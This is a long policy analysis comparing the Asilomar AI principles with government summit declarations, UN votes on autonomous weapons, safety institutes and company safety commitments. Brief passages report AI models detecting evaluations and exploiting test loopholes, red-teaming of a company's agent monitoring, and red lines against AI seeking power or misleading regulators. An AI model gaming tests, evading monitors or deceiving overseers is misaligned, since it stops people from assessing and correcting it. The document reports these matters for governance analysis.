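The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy does little to advance Asilomar principle 18, which says that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. Two rival countries could each build a million autonomous drones and still comply fully, provided their lawyers and engineers approved every model. The first version, from February 2023, included a promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that countries joined that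 November did not.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries supported a more specific "blueprint", but China did not. The blueprint restored the promise about nuclear weapons. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text, and the United States and China did not. Support fell as the texts became more specific, though worse relations between the major powers probably contributed.

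### Votes at the United Nations

On 1 November 2023, the day of the Bletchley Declaration, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. India, which supported the declaration, voted against the resolution. Governments were therefore well aware of autonomous weapons when they left them out of the declaration.

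The full Assembly adopted the resolution in December with 152 votes in favour (Human Rights Watch, 2024) and has passed one on the subject every year since. The later vote totals come from the records of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and its 2025 successor. The United Nations reported that a separate resolution on military uses of AI in general passed in the same session as the 2025 text.

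| Full Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | 91% |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | 90% |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | 93% |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | 94% |

All four would have passed Asilomar's 90% bar, though only narrowly in 2024. The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons also warns of "the risk of an emerging arms race", according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2025), which is very close to principle 18. The group's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports about the same level of support in autumn 2026.

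The General Assembly resolutions won large majorities partly because their demands were modest. Human Rights Watch explains that the 2024 resolution arranged informal consultations instead of treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed negotiations. Resolutions of this kind are not binding. The 2025 resolution on military AI only arranged informal exchanges in Geneva, but the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi still voted against it.

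The 2024 vote also gives a rough idea of how a clause on autonomous weapons would have fared at the AI summits. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists none of the 28 Bletchley countries as voting against the resolution, but six as abstaining: China, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Ukraine. A mild clause might have survived at Bletchley, since abstaining is not the same as refusing to sign, but a call for a treaty almost certainly would not have.

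### The talks in Geneva

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2013, its members agreed on a mandate to discuss autonomous weapons. They then held three informal expert meetings before setting up a formal expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block an agreement.

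At the review conference of December 2021, the parties could agree only to keep talking. Fortune (2021) names the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents of binding limits. Two years later, the parties gave the experts the clearer task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant the experts could write the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

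The Dutch chair drafted a text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries declared it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts finished their work on 5 September 2026 with a report that Human Rights Watch (2026) considered significantly watered down. Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva quoted by The Express Tribune (2026), named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind principle 18 nearly ten years earlier, co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations to start in November.

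The next review conference took place in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia also objected to the EU's speaking rights. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen that the conference spent the whole week in informal session as a result.

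After arguing overnight over a few words, the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. The agreement does not use the word "negotiate", and according to Rauf, Russia insisted on dropping "prohibitions and restrictions". The agreement also leaves open whether the instrument will be binding.

Deen's headline calls this a dead end, which seems a little too strong. In 2023 the parties asked for elements of an instrument, and now they have asked for the instrument itself. One diplomat who favoured new law told Farge that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". But the change in wording took three years, and any party can still veto the outcome. Tegmark complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities".

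Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as they did with cluster munitions. After talks under the convention stalled, a group of states led by Norway negotiated a ban in 2007 and 2008 through the Oslo Process. More than 100 countries have joined the ban, but not the United States, Russia or China, and in 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could protect civilians in many wars and make the weapons less acceptable. It would do less to prevent an arms race, because the countries most likely to race would probably not join.

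### Other forums and existing law

Governments respond to the complaint that they left themselves out of the summit texts by saying that security matters belong in other forums and that the law already protects people's rights. The first argument has some merit. South Korea hosted the AI summit in May 2024 and the REAIM conference on military AI four months later, and kept the two subjects apart. The UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that leaders welcomed at Seoul is explicitly limited to the "non-military domain". Arms control also requires military officers and weapons inspectors, who would have had little to add to a discussion of how companies test chatbots.

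But the ministers did not apply this division consistently. Chemical and biological weapons have their own treaties and meetings, yet the ministers named those treaties and affirmed that states should act consistently with them. They could have written a similar sentence about autonomous weapons, like the one in the UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution, which affirms that existing international law applies to these weapons.

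Existing law already provides similar protections in some places. The EU's AI Act classifies AI that helps judges interpret the law as high-risk, and once the rules for that category apply, people will have a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them. These provisions are fairly close to principle 8. European data protection law already gives people much of what principle 12 requires. Elsewhere, legal protection is weaker. The main global treaty on civil and political rights protects privacy and fair trials, but Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which all agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement, have not joined it. China has signed but not ratified it.

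The AI Act does not apply to AI used only for military or national security purposes. The closest legal equivalent to principle 17 is the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, which opened for signature in September 2024. It excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. Governments are discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, but there are no equivalent talks on AI surveillance by intelligence agencies. OECD members did agree in 2022 on voluntary principles for government access to personal data held by companies.

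Older human rights law still applies to such agencies, but enforcement is slow. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed Britain's mass interception of communications, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that the system had violated the right to privacy.

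## Scientific advice, safety testing and the duties of AI companies

Governments avoided limits on their own use of AI, but they did more for scientific advice and safety testing than the Asilomar participants had asked. Principle 3 in the Future of Life Institute's list calls for "constructive and healthy exchange between AI researchers and policy-makers". It gives neither group a task, so occasional informal contact would arguably satisfy it. The Bletchley and Seoul summits led to a regular scientific report, a network of public institutes that test AI models, and a set of safety promises from companies.

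### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley backed a report, led by Yoshua Bengio, on what scientists know about advanced AI and its risks. An interim edition came out just before the Seoul summit, followed by the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that a team of more than 30 people summarised existing research for the second edition, and that outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. Senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations and an advisory panel then commented on a full draft, and the writers decided which comments to accept. According to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated one member of the panel.

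Government delegates to the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, approve its summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow and can soften the wording, but it makes the summary hard for a government to disown. Bengio's report doesn't need government approval, so its writers can be franker, but ministers can ignore it more easily.

Ministers who rely on a safety institute need to know the limits of safety testing. In the report, Bengio and his colleagues warn that models now more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

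A yearly report goes out of date quickly. The February 2026 edition describes AI agents as reliably completing some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) described an Anthropic model that had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Bengio's team published two shorter updates in late 2025 to help keep the report current.

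The International AI Safety Report also makes no policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected, but it leaves the choice to governments. This probably helps to keep countries that disagree about regulation on the same panel. It also means that communication is mostly from the panel to governments, because no government has to reply to the findings.

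The report's 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition is narrower and concentrates on risks from the most capable models. The United States had a member on the first panel, but it is the only one of the 28 original Bletchley countries that did not nominate one for the second.

### The safety institutes

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on the second day of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement from that day, records an agreement between governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before and after release. Only ten countries and the EU took part, without China. The same group later agreed to the Seoul Declaration.

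In a typical test, a company gives the institute access to a model, often with some safeguards switched off. Specialists then try to get the model to do something dangerous, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and tell the company what they found. The British institute can't demand access or stop a release. Its influence comes from its expertise, its publications and companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

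At Seoul, leaders wanted to connect AI safety institutes in an international network. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) calls this a "shared ambition". The network first met in San Francisco that November, with nine countries and the EU as members. Members have since run joint tests of models in several languages and of AI agents, partly to learn how much small differences in method change the results. This work is necessary because two countries can't rely on each other's tests if the same model passes in one and fails in the other.

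Governments renamed their AI safety institutes as political priorities changed. In February 2025 Britain's became the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on crime and national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is the industry's main contact in government and also evaluates foreign models. The international network of institutes dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons continued under the new names, so the most serious work changed less than it appeared to, but people worried about biased hiring systems lost more.

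The British institute's work includes the self-replication tests in *RepliBench* and free testing software that other researchers use. But its access to American models depends partly on the US government. Linford (2026), in *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen*, reports that the US government dropped a request for American companies to withhold new models from the institute. While that request stood, Britain risked losing access to the models that most needed testing, despite having some of the best testers in the world.

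The American government has meanwhile intervened more forcefully at home. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*. Neither the Asilomar Principles nor the summit texts provided for a government to hold back a model.

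### Money for safety research

Under Asilomar principle 2, investment in AI should come with funding for research on "ensuring its beneficial use", including questions in computer science, economics, law and ethics. The principle applies to anyone who invests in AI, but it sets no amount for this funding, and nobody checks whether investors provide it.

Governments mostly treated funding for AI innovation separately from funding for safety. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers recognised their role in prioritising investment "for AI innovation" but included no matching sentence about funding for safety. The chair's statement from Bletchley comes closer to principle 2, recording that governments plan to invest in testing and other safety research, "depending on their circumstances". But this plan covered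 public money, and the companies at the summit, which had far more to invest, made no equivalent promise.

Spending has varied widely. In 2023 Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its institute. Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million in 2024, no more than Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$2.4 billion for AI, of which C$50 million, or about 2%, was for a safety institute. A government could say that this share complies with principle 2, because the principle sets no minimum such as the third of research budgets that the scientists requested.

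Governments and companies now fund some of this research together. In July 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI under control, with partners that included Canada's institute, Amazon and Anthropic. The fund is close to what the Asilomar drafters had in mind, though it is tiny compared with what those companies spend on building models, and it leaves out most of the economic and legal research named in principle 2.

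### Openness between developers

Under Principle 4, researchers and developers should have "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency". The summit texts weaken this principle by changing who receives the information. At Bletchley, governments wanted companies to be more open mainly with officials and the public about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. A company can publish a long safety report without telling its competitors anything useful about a flaw that affects them all.

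Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement in 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm. In February 2026 the Forum announced that members had successfully shared such information, but the Future of Life Institute notes that the announcement gave no details about which companies or what kinds of incident were involved. Companies may have good reasons to keep a security flaw secret. Publishing the number of warnings, however, would show the public whether the agreement works, and it would not help an attacker.

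Public disclosure is also patchy. The G7 countries run a voluntary questionnaire on safety practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. Of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had answered it. Meta, xAI and Mistral, all based in G7 countries, had not. The other three companies are Chinese.

### Taking a model through the Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are more specific than anything governments promised for themselves. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' copy of the text has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four contain the main procedure.

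Suppose a company worries that a model it has trained could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Paragraph I requires a risk assessment before release, so the company recruits 80 people without laboratory experience and gives them a set of harmless tasks that require similar skills. Half can use only the internet, and the other half can also use the model. Four people in the first group succeed (10%), compared with 14 in the second (35%).

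Under paragraph II, the company must set a threshold, and it has chosen a doubling of the success rate. The model multiplied the success rate by 3.5, which is over the threshold.

Under paragraph III, the company must explain how it will reduce the risk. It trains the model to refuse dangerous questions, adds a filter and repeats the experiment with 80 new people. This time four succeed without the model and seven with it. The ratio is now 1.75, below the threshold, so the company releases the model. If no safeguard had brought the ratio below 2, paragraph IV would have committed the company "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

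That is a serious promise, but the company makes almost every judgment it depends on. The company decided which danger to test for, set the threshold at 2 instead of 1.5, and decided how hard the volunteers should try to get round the filter. Paragraph IV lets it continue "only if they assess" that the remaining risk is below the threshold, and the company's own staff make that assessment.

The result is also much less certain than it looks. With only 40 people in each group, a ratio of 1.75 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 5.5, so the safeguarded model might give no help at all, or it might help more than the original model seemed to. A cautious company would run a larger experiment, but a company in a hurry would call this a pass and could still claim to have followed the commitments.

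The text gives governments and independent experts a mostly advisory role. Companies should consider outside evaluations, and their governments' input on thresholds, only "as appropriate". Under paragraph VIII they must explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", so a company could answer that none are. Paragraph VII lets a company withhold commercially sensitive information if it judges that the damage from publishing it would outweigh the benefit to society.

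Under a stricter sentence near the end of the text, it should be "possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A threshold defined as a doubled success rate meets this standard because an outsider with the data could calculate whether it had been crossed. A threshold such as "meaningful assistance" would be much more open to dispute.

### Who kept the promise

The companies had to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Ten companies had published something by then, if xAI's draft counts. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the 16 original signatories had not fully met the commitments. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, cites Midas's tracker as showing that six companies met the commitments in full, four met them in part and six fell short.

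Four more companies (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI) joined three days before the deadline, according to MLex (2025). The next full count, in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed that the number of signatories had risen to 20. The table combines that document with METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the frameworks' contents.

| What signatories had done | Date | Number |
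|---|---|---|
| Met every part of the commitments | February 2025 | 6 of 16 |
| Published a safety framework | December 2025 | 12 of 20 |
| Included capability thresholds | December 2025 | 9 of 20 |
| Set conditions for halting deployment | December 2025 | 9 of 20 |
| Set conditions for halting development | December 2025 | 8 of 20 |
| Included thresholds and both kinds of halt | December 2025 | 6 of 20 |

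Ten of the 12 frameworks came from the original 16 companies, so that group's total had not grown since Paris. The deadline apparently prompted companies that were willing to publish, and the others faced few consequences for missing it. Of the other six, IBM and Samsung published documents about AI governance that METR didn't count as frameworks for severe risks, and the remaining four had published nothing.

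One of the six was the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, as saying it is "imperative" to prioritise robust safety measures. He later signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which no other company leader in the *AI Safety Index* had done. But the index found that by mid-2026 neither Zhipu nor France's Mistral had published a framework. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, but in December 2024 it joined 16 other Chinese companies in a domestic pledge that the Carnegie Endowment considers very similar.

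Publishing a framework also does not guarantee that it is good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the 12 frameworks and found that a company could reach 54%, three times the median score, by adopting the best practices that its peers already used. The study also found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

Some of the firmest promises then became weaker. By July 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own near a dangerous threshold, in some cases depending on what competitors did. These are four of the six companies in the last row of the table. The index doesn't cover the other two, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, campaigns for stricter rules, but a panel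 of seven outside experts did the grading.

Anthropic's change came with version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision can be reasonable, because a policy written for the models of 2023 would be of little use now. The Seoul text provides for companies' approaches to evolve and calls for companies to explain their reasons in public. But a promise to stop seems to be more than an approach, and it does little to restrain a company that can rewrite it when close to the threshold.

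The law has made part of the Seoul text compulsory. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice accept much the same obligations. This improves on a voluntary pledge, but it may also encourage vagueness, since a company legally bound by its framework has a reason to put less in it.

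### The thresholds that governments planned

Ministers at Seoul wanted shared thresholds as well as those set by companies, and their "ambition" was to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK government described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds.

The OECD held a public consultation on thresholds in the summer of 2024. But there is no public record that governments had joint proposals ready by February 2025, and the Paris statement contains no thresholds. Governments therefore appear to have missed their target, which they had described as an ambition rather than a commitment.

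Common thresholds would prevent one company from releasing a model that another considers too dangerous. If a second company set its limit at five times the normal success rate instead of two, the unprotected model from the earlier example, with a ratio of 3.5, would be too dangerous for the first company but acceptable to the second. People anywhere could then use the second company's model, so the first company's caution would achieve little. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, made a similar point when the companies signed at Seoul, arguing that thresholds needed to be compatible across companies and countries.

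Governments had some reason to wait for better science before setting thresholds. Nobody knew in 2024 how well a laboratory exercise predicts a real attack, and a badly chosen threshold in an international agreement would be hard to change. But governments could have published a provisional threshold for one danger, such as biological weapons, and revised it as evidence came in. Companies were already doing this with no better evidence.

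Governments have since required companies to set thresholds but have not chosen the levels themselves. The EU's code asks for measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's law requires large developers to explain how they define and assess their thresholds. The Trump administration has gone further in one way, with a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI, but it decided not to release the framework publicly (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). The framework may well contain thresholds. Keeping it secret makes it harder for attackers to learn what officials are looking for, but also prevents other countries from adopting or assessing the standard.

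### Outside checks in 2026

By late 2026, the most promising way to check companies' self-assessments was to give outside evaluators internal access, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. METR has worked with both companies, and with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, on pilot assessments of frontier risks. It has also looked for ways round the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, a form of red-teaming that it could not have done from the company's published framework alone.

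These evaluators have much less power than examiners inside large banks. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business, and the bank can't send the examiner away. METR depends on companies for access to their models and has accepted free use of them for its research. It can embarrass a company but can't stop it from releasing a model. In the invented example, an evaluator inside the company could point out that 80 volunteers were too few, but the managers could still release the model.

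Outsiders also need to hear when something goes wrong. In 2026 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. By contrast, California's law requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and New York's within 72 hours. The EU's code allows between two and 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is.

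These rules apply only in the places that made them. In November 2026 a group of countries and companies backed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has published a preliminary report, could advise on such a framework. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to negotiate.

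## Why the texts differ: author, date or procedure

Researchers and company heads agreed on the Asilomar principles in 2017 by a 90% vote. Governments agreed on the summit texts in 2023 and 2024, and each could refuse to sign. The texts therefore differ in author, date and procedure. A demand may be missing from the Bletchley Declaration because governments did not want it, because people had lost interest in it since 2017, or because a single delegation objected. Documents from other groups and other years help to separate these explanations, though not perfectly.

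### Scientists and governments in the same week

In October 2023, AI scientists from China, the United States, Britain and other countries met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The same series produced the Beijing red lines five months later. The scientists released a joint statement on 31 October, one day before the Bletchley Declaration, so the date can't explain the differences between the two texts.

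*Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, lists 19 signatories. They include Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who were all at Asilomar, and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Bletchley wording in the table comes from the UK government's copy.

| Subject | Ditchley statement, 31 October | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November |
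|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | "an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Competition | Governments should "rein in reckless competition" | Nothing |
| Registration | Compulsory for creating, selling or using models above a capability threshold | Nothing |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of model safety and information security | "appropriate evaluation metrics" and tools for safety testing |
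| Shutdown | Immediate, for every copy of a system that crosses a red line | Nothing |
| Research budgets | Leading developers should spend a third of their AI research budget on safety | A research network, with no amount |

The scientists and the governments both worried about misuse, false information and AI that escapes human control, and both wanted countries to cooperate on safety research. The main difference is that the scientists wanted to compel developers of the most advanced models to satisfy regulators, during training as well as before release, that a system would not cross a red line. Russell said that developers who couldn't do this "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." At Bletchley, governments only encouraged developers to be open about their plans.

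The scientists also kept the word "values". They wanted AI to follow its designer's intent "as well as appropriate norms and values", whereas governments mentioned only human intent. And they warned that even well-aligned AI could "destabilize or disempower existing institutions", which is close to the concern behind principle 17.

But the scientists didn't have to run the system they proposed. They wanted registration to cover the use of powerful models, as well as open-source copies and derivatives. Read literally, that includes a hospital using such a model to summarise patients' notes and a student adapting a downloaded copy. Shutting down every copy of a model is even harder once thousands of people have it on their own computers. Officials who would have to hire the inspectors and take the blame when something went wrong had good reason to want a narrower rule. That doesn't explain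 why they proposed no registration at all, since a register of the few companies training the largest models would be fairly easy to run.

The Ditchley signatories were not a cross-section of AI researchers either. They had come to a meeting about extreme risks, and one of them, Sana Khareghani, had previously run the British government's Office for AI. Anyone who disliked the statement could decline to sign, and the others could still publish it. At Bletchley, a country's refusal to sign would have embarrassed the hosts, so they had a strong reason to change the wording. The comparison therefore removes the effect of the date, but it does not separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of the procedure.

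### Beijing and Seoul

The scientists' Beijing statement of March 2024 came two months before the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Besides its limit on AI that copies or improves itself, IDAIS lists four red lines. No AI system should:

- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious losses
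- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The ministers covered two of these four subjects, weapons and deception, in the text that the Australian government reproduces. They narrowed weapons to chemical and biological ones in the hands of non-state actors, and mentioned deception as one way for a model to evade human oversight. They left out cyberattacks, although governments had named cybersecurity as a concern at Bletchley. They also left out AI that seeks power, which had appeared in Britain's leaked draft of the Bletchley Declaration.

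The scientists and governments were closer on subjects than they had been in October, but still far apart on duties. The scientists wanted countries to start registering models and large training runs immediately. They also wanted access to global markets to depend on an international audit of whether a country's rules met a common standard. Under their proposals, developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. The ministers planned to identify thresholds and promote outside evaluations.

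A government would find the market condition hard to accept, because foreign auditors could stop its companies from selling AI abroad. Such a condition is still conceivable, since the United States already prevents a country's airlines from starting new routes to America if that country's aviation regulator fails an American safety assessment.

The scientists did not soften their demands to match what governments would accept. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces the recommendations they made in Venice later in 2024. One was that states could require developers to have independent experts approve a safety case, a detailed argument that a system is unlikely to do harm, before training or releasing a highly capable model. Another was to give AI engineers a personal duty to protect the public, as doctors have. Yao signed all three statements, according to *International Dialogues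 on AI Safety*, so a change of membership doesn't fully explain why the demands stayed firm. The next summit text, from Paris, was weaker on risk than the Bletchley and Seoul declarations.

### What governments wanted in 2019

Earlier government texts show how much the date mattered. In May 2019, 42 countries adopted the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. In June the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. At least 21 of the 28 countries at Bletchley had already supported one or the other, so the earlier texts and the Bletchley declaration have similar authors, and the main difference is the date.

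The 2019 principles contain nothing about catastrophes, dangerous capabilities or AI that escapes control. On safety, governments wanted AI systems to work properly throughout their lifetime and not to "pose unreasonable safety risk", a standard that could also apply to ordinary machinery. Four years later, many of the same governments acknowledged that AI might do catastrophic harm. The most likely reason for the change is the events in between, especially the release of ChatGPT and the public warnings from scientists that followed.

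The older texts are stronger on some other subjects. In 2019, governments included human dignity, which they left out of the summit texts. They also wanted people harmed by an AI system to get an explanation they could understand, so that they could challenge its output. They called for support for workers who lost their jobs to AI, whereas the Seoul ministers mentioned only new skills. Governments were evidently able to agree on these points, and may have left them out of the summit texts because the summits were mainly about frontier AI and the older principles still applied. The leaders at Seoul welcomed the latest version of the OECD principles, which governments had updated earlier that month.

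The G20 text also calls for respect for "democratic values", and China endorsed it. Governments can endorse that phrase even if they disagree about what democracy means, so its absence from the Bletchley Declaration is poor evidence that China would have blocked it.

With these extra documents, it is possible to look again at the four principles that governments dropped.

| Dropped principle | Governments in 2019 | Scientists at Ditchley and Beijing | Governments at Bletchley and Seoul |
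|---|---|---|---|
| 5: no corner-cutting between rivals | No | Partly, on "reckless competition" | No |
| 8: auditable explanations in court | Partly, through the right to challenge an AI system's output | No | No |
| 18: no arms race in autonomous weapons | No | No | No |
| 23: superintelligence only for everyone's benefit | No | Partly, through shared benefits from artificial general intelligence | No |

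The differences over Principles 5 and 23 fit an explanation based on who wrote the texts. Governments left out both ideas in 2019 and again at the summits, while scientists were still raising versions of them in 2023 and 2024. The difference over Principle 8 fits an explanation based on date better, or at least one based on the shift towards frontier AI, because governments had come closer to the principle in 2019 than they or the scientists did later.

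The omission of Principle 18, on autonomous weapons, is more surprising because the scientists left the subject out too, even though Tegmark's institute has campaigned against these weapons for years. They presumably thought that a meeting on frontier AI was the wrong place for it. Governments can give the same reason, so their silence at the summits is weaker evidence of self-interest than it looks. Their votes and arguments elsewhere are better evidence.

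Between 2019 and 2024, governments came much closer to agreeing with the Asilomar participants about which dangers deserve attention. Meanwhile, some of the leading scientists moved from broad principles to calling for registration, audits and compulsory shutdown, and their demands grew faster than governments were willing to follow.

### What surveys of AI principles add

The few documents compared here could be unusual. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, covers a larger set of 84, of which 22.6% came from companies and 21.4% from government agencies. Transparency appears in 73 of them (87%), justice and fairness in 68 (81%), privacy in 47 (56%), dignity in 13 (15%) and solidarity in 6 (7%). The summit texts look ordinary in omitting dignity, since most of the surveyed documents omit it too. The survey doesn't break these counts down by type of author, but it found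 that public bodies put particular emphasis on jobs, while the private sector was the main source of technical solutions for transparency.

*Principled Artificial Intelligence*, by Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, compares 36 documents and sorts their contents into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36, privacy in 97% and human control of technology in 69%. The sample includes the Asilomar principles, which never mention bias or discrimination, so the fairness theme must be broad enough to include shared benefits.

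The best evidence on authors comes from *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021), which examined 112 English-language documents from 2016 to mid-2019. For each document, the study scored 25 topics as 0 if absent, 1 if mentioned in passing and 2 if discussed properly.

| Type of author | Documents | Average number of topics covered | Average score per topic | Discussed specific laws in detail |
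|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | 54 (48%) | 16.6 | 1.02 | More than half |
| NGOs, including universities | 32 (29%) | 15.5 | 1.02 | About a third |
| Companies | 26 (23%) | 12 | 0.76 | About a fifth |

Schiff and colleagues counted documents from conferences and workshops as NGO documents, so the Asilomar principles would belong in the second row. Public bodies and NGOs covered nearly the same number of topics in the same depth. Companies differed more from both, but their documents were also much shorter, averaging 14 pages compared with 39 for public bodies and 46 for NGOs.

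The priorities differed more than the totals. Public bodies gave far more attention to economic growth and unemployment. When they discussed lost jobs, they usually favoured education and retraining over larger changes to social safety nets. The Seoul ministers' text, written five years later, fits this pattern and differs in the same way from principle 15, on sharing the prosperity that AI creates. This difference therefore seems to reflect a lasting habit of governments.

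Artificial general intelligence and existential threats were among the least discussed topics in the whole collection, and most documents that mentioned them dismissed them as uncertain or unrealistic. The Asilomar principles were therefore unusual among researchers' documents as well as governments'. In 2017, concern about existential risk was the view of one group of researchers, whose hosts had founded an institute to work on such risks, so it would be misleading to treat it as the view of researchers in general that governments then weakened.

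None of these collections includes documents from after 2019, so they can't show whether researchers and governments still differed in the same ways after ChatGPT changed the debate.

### Vetoes and votes

The decision rule could have weakened the summit texts even if governments and researchers had wanted exactly the same things. Suppose that each of the 29 parties at Bletchley (28 countries and the EU) had a 3% chance of objecting to a particular phrase, and that each made up its mind independently. The phrase survives only if nobody objects, and the chance of that is

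0.97^29 ≈ 0.41.

If a hundred people vote on the same phrase under the 90% rule, each with the same 3% chance of objecting, three will object on average. Defeating the phrase takes 11 objections, so it passes more than 99.9% of the time.

| Chance that each party or person objects | Survives 29 vetoes | Survives 11 vetoes | Passes a 90% vote of 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
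| 3% | 41% | 72% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 23% | 57% | 99% |
| 10% | 5% | 31% | 58% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 9% | 0.6% |

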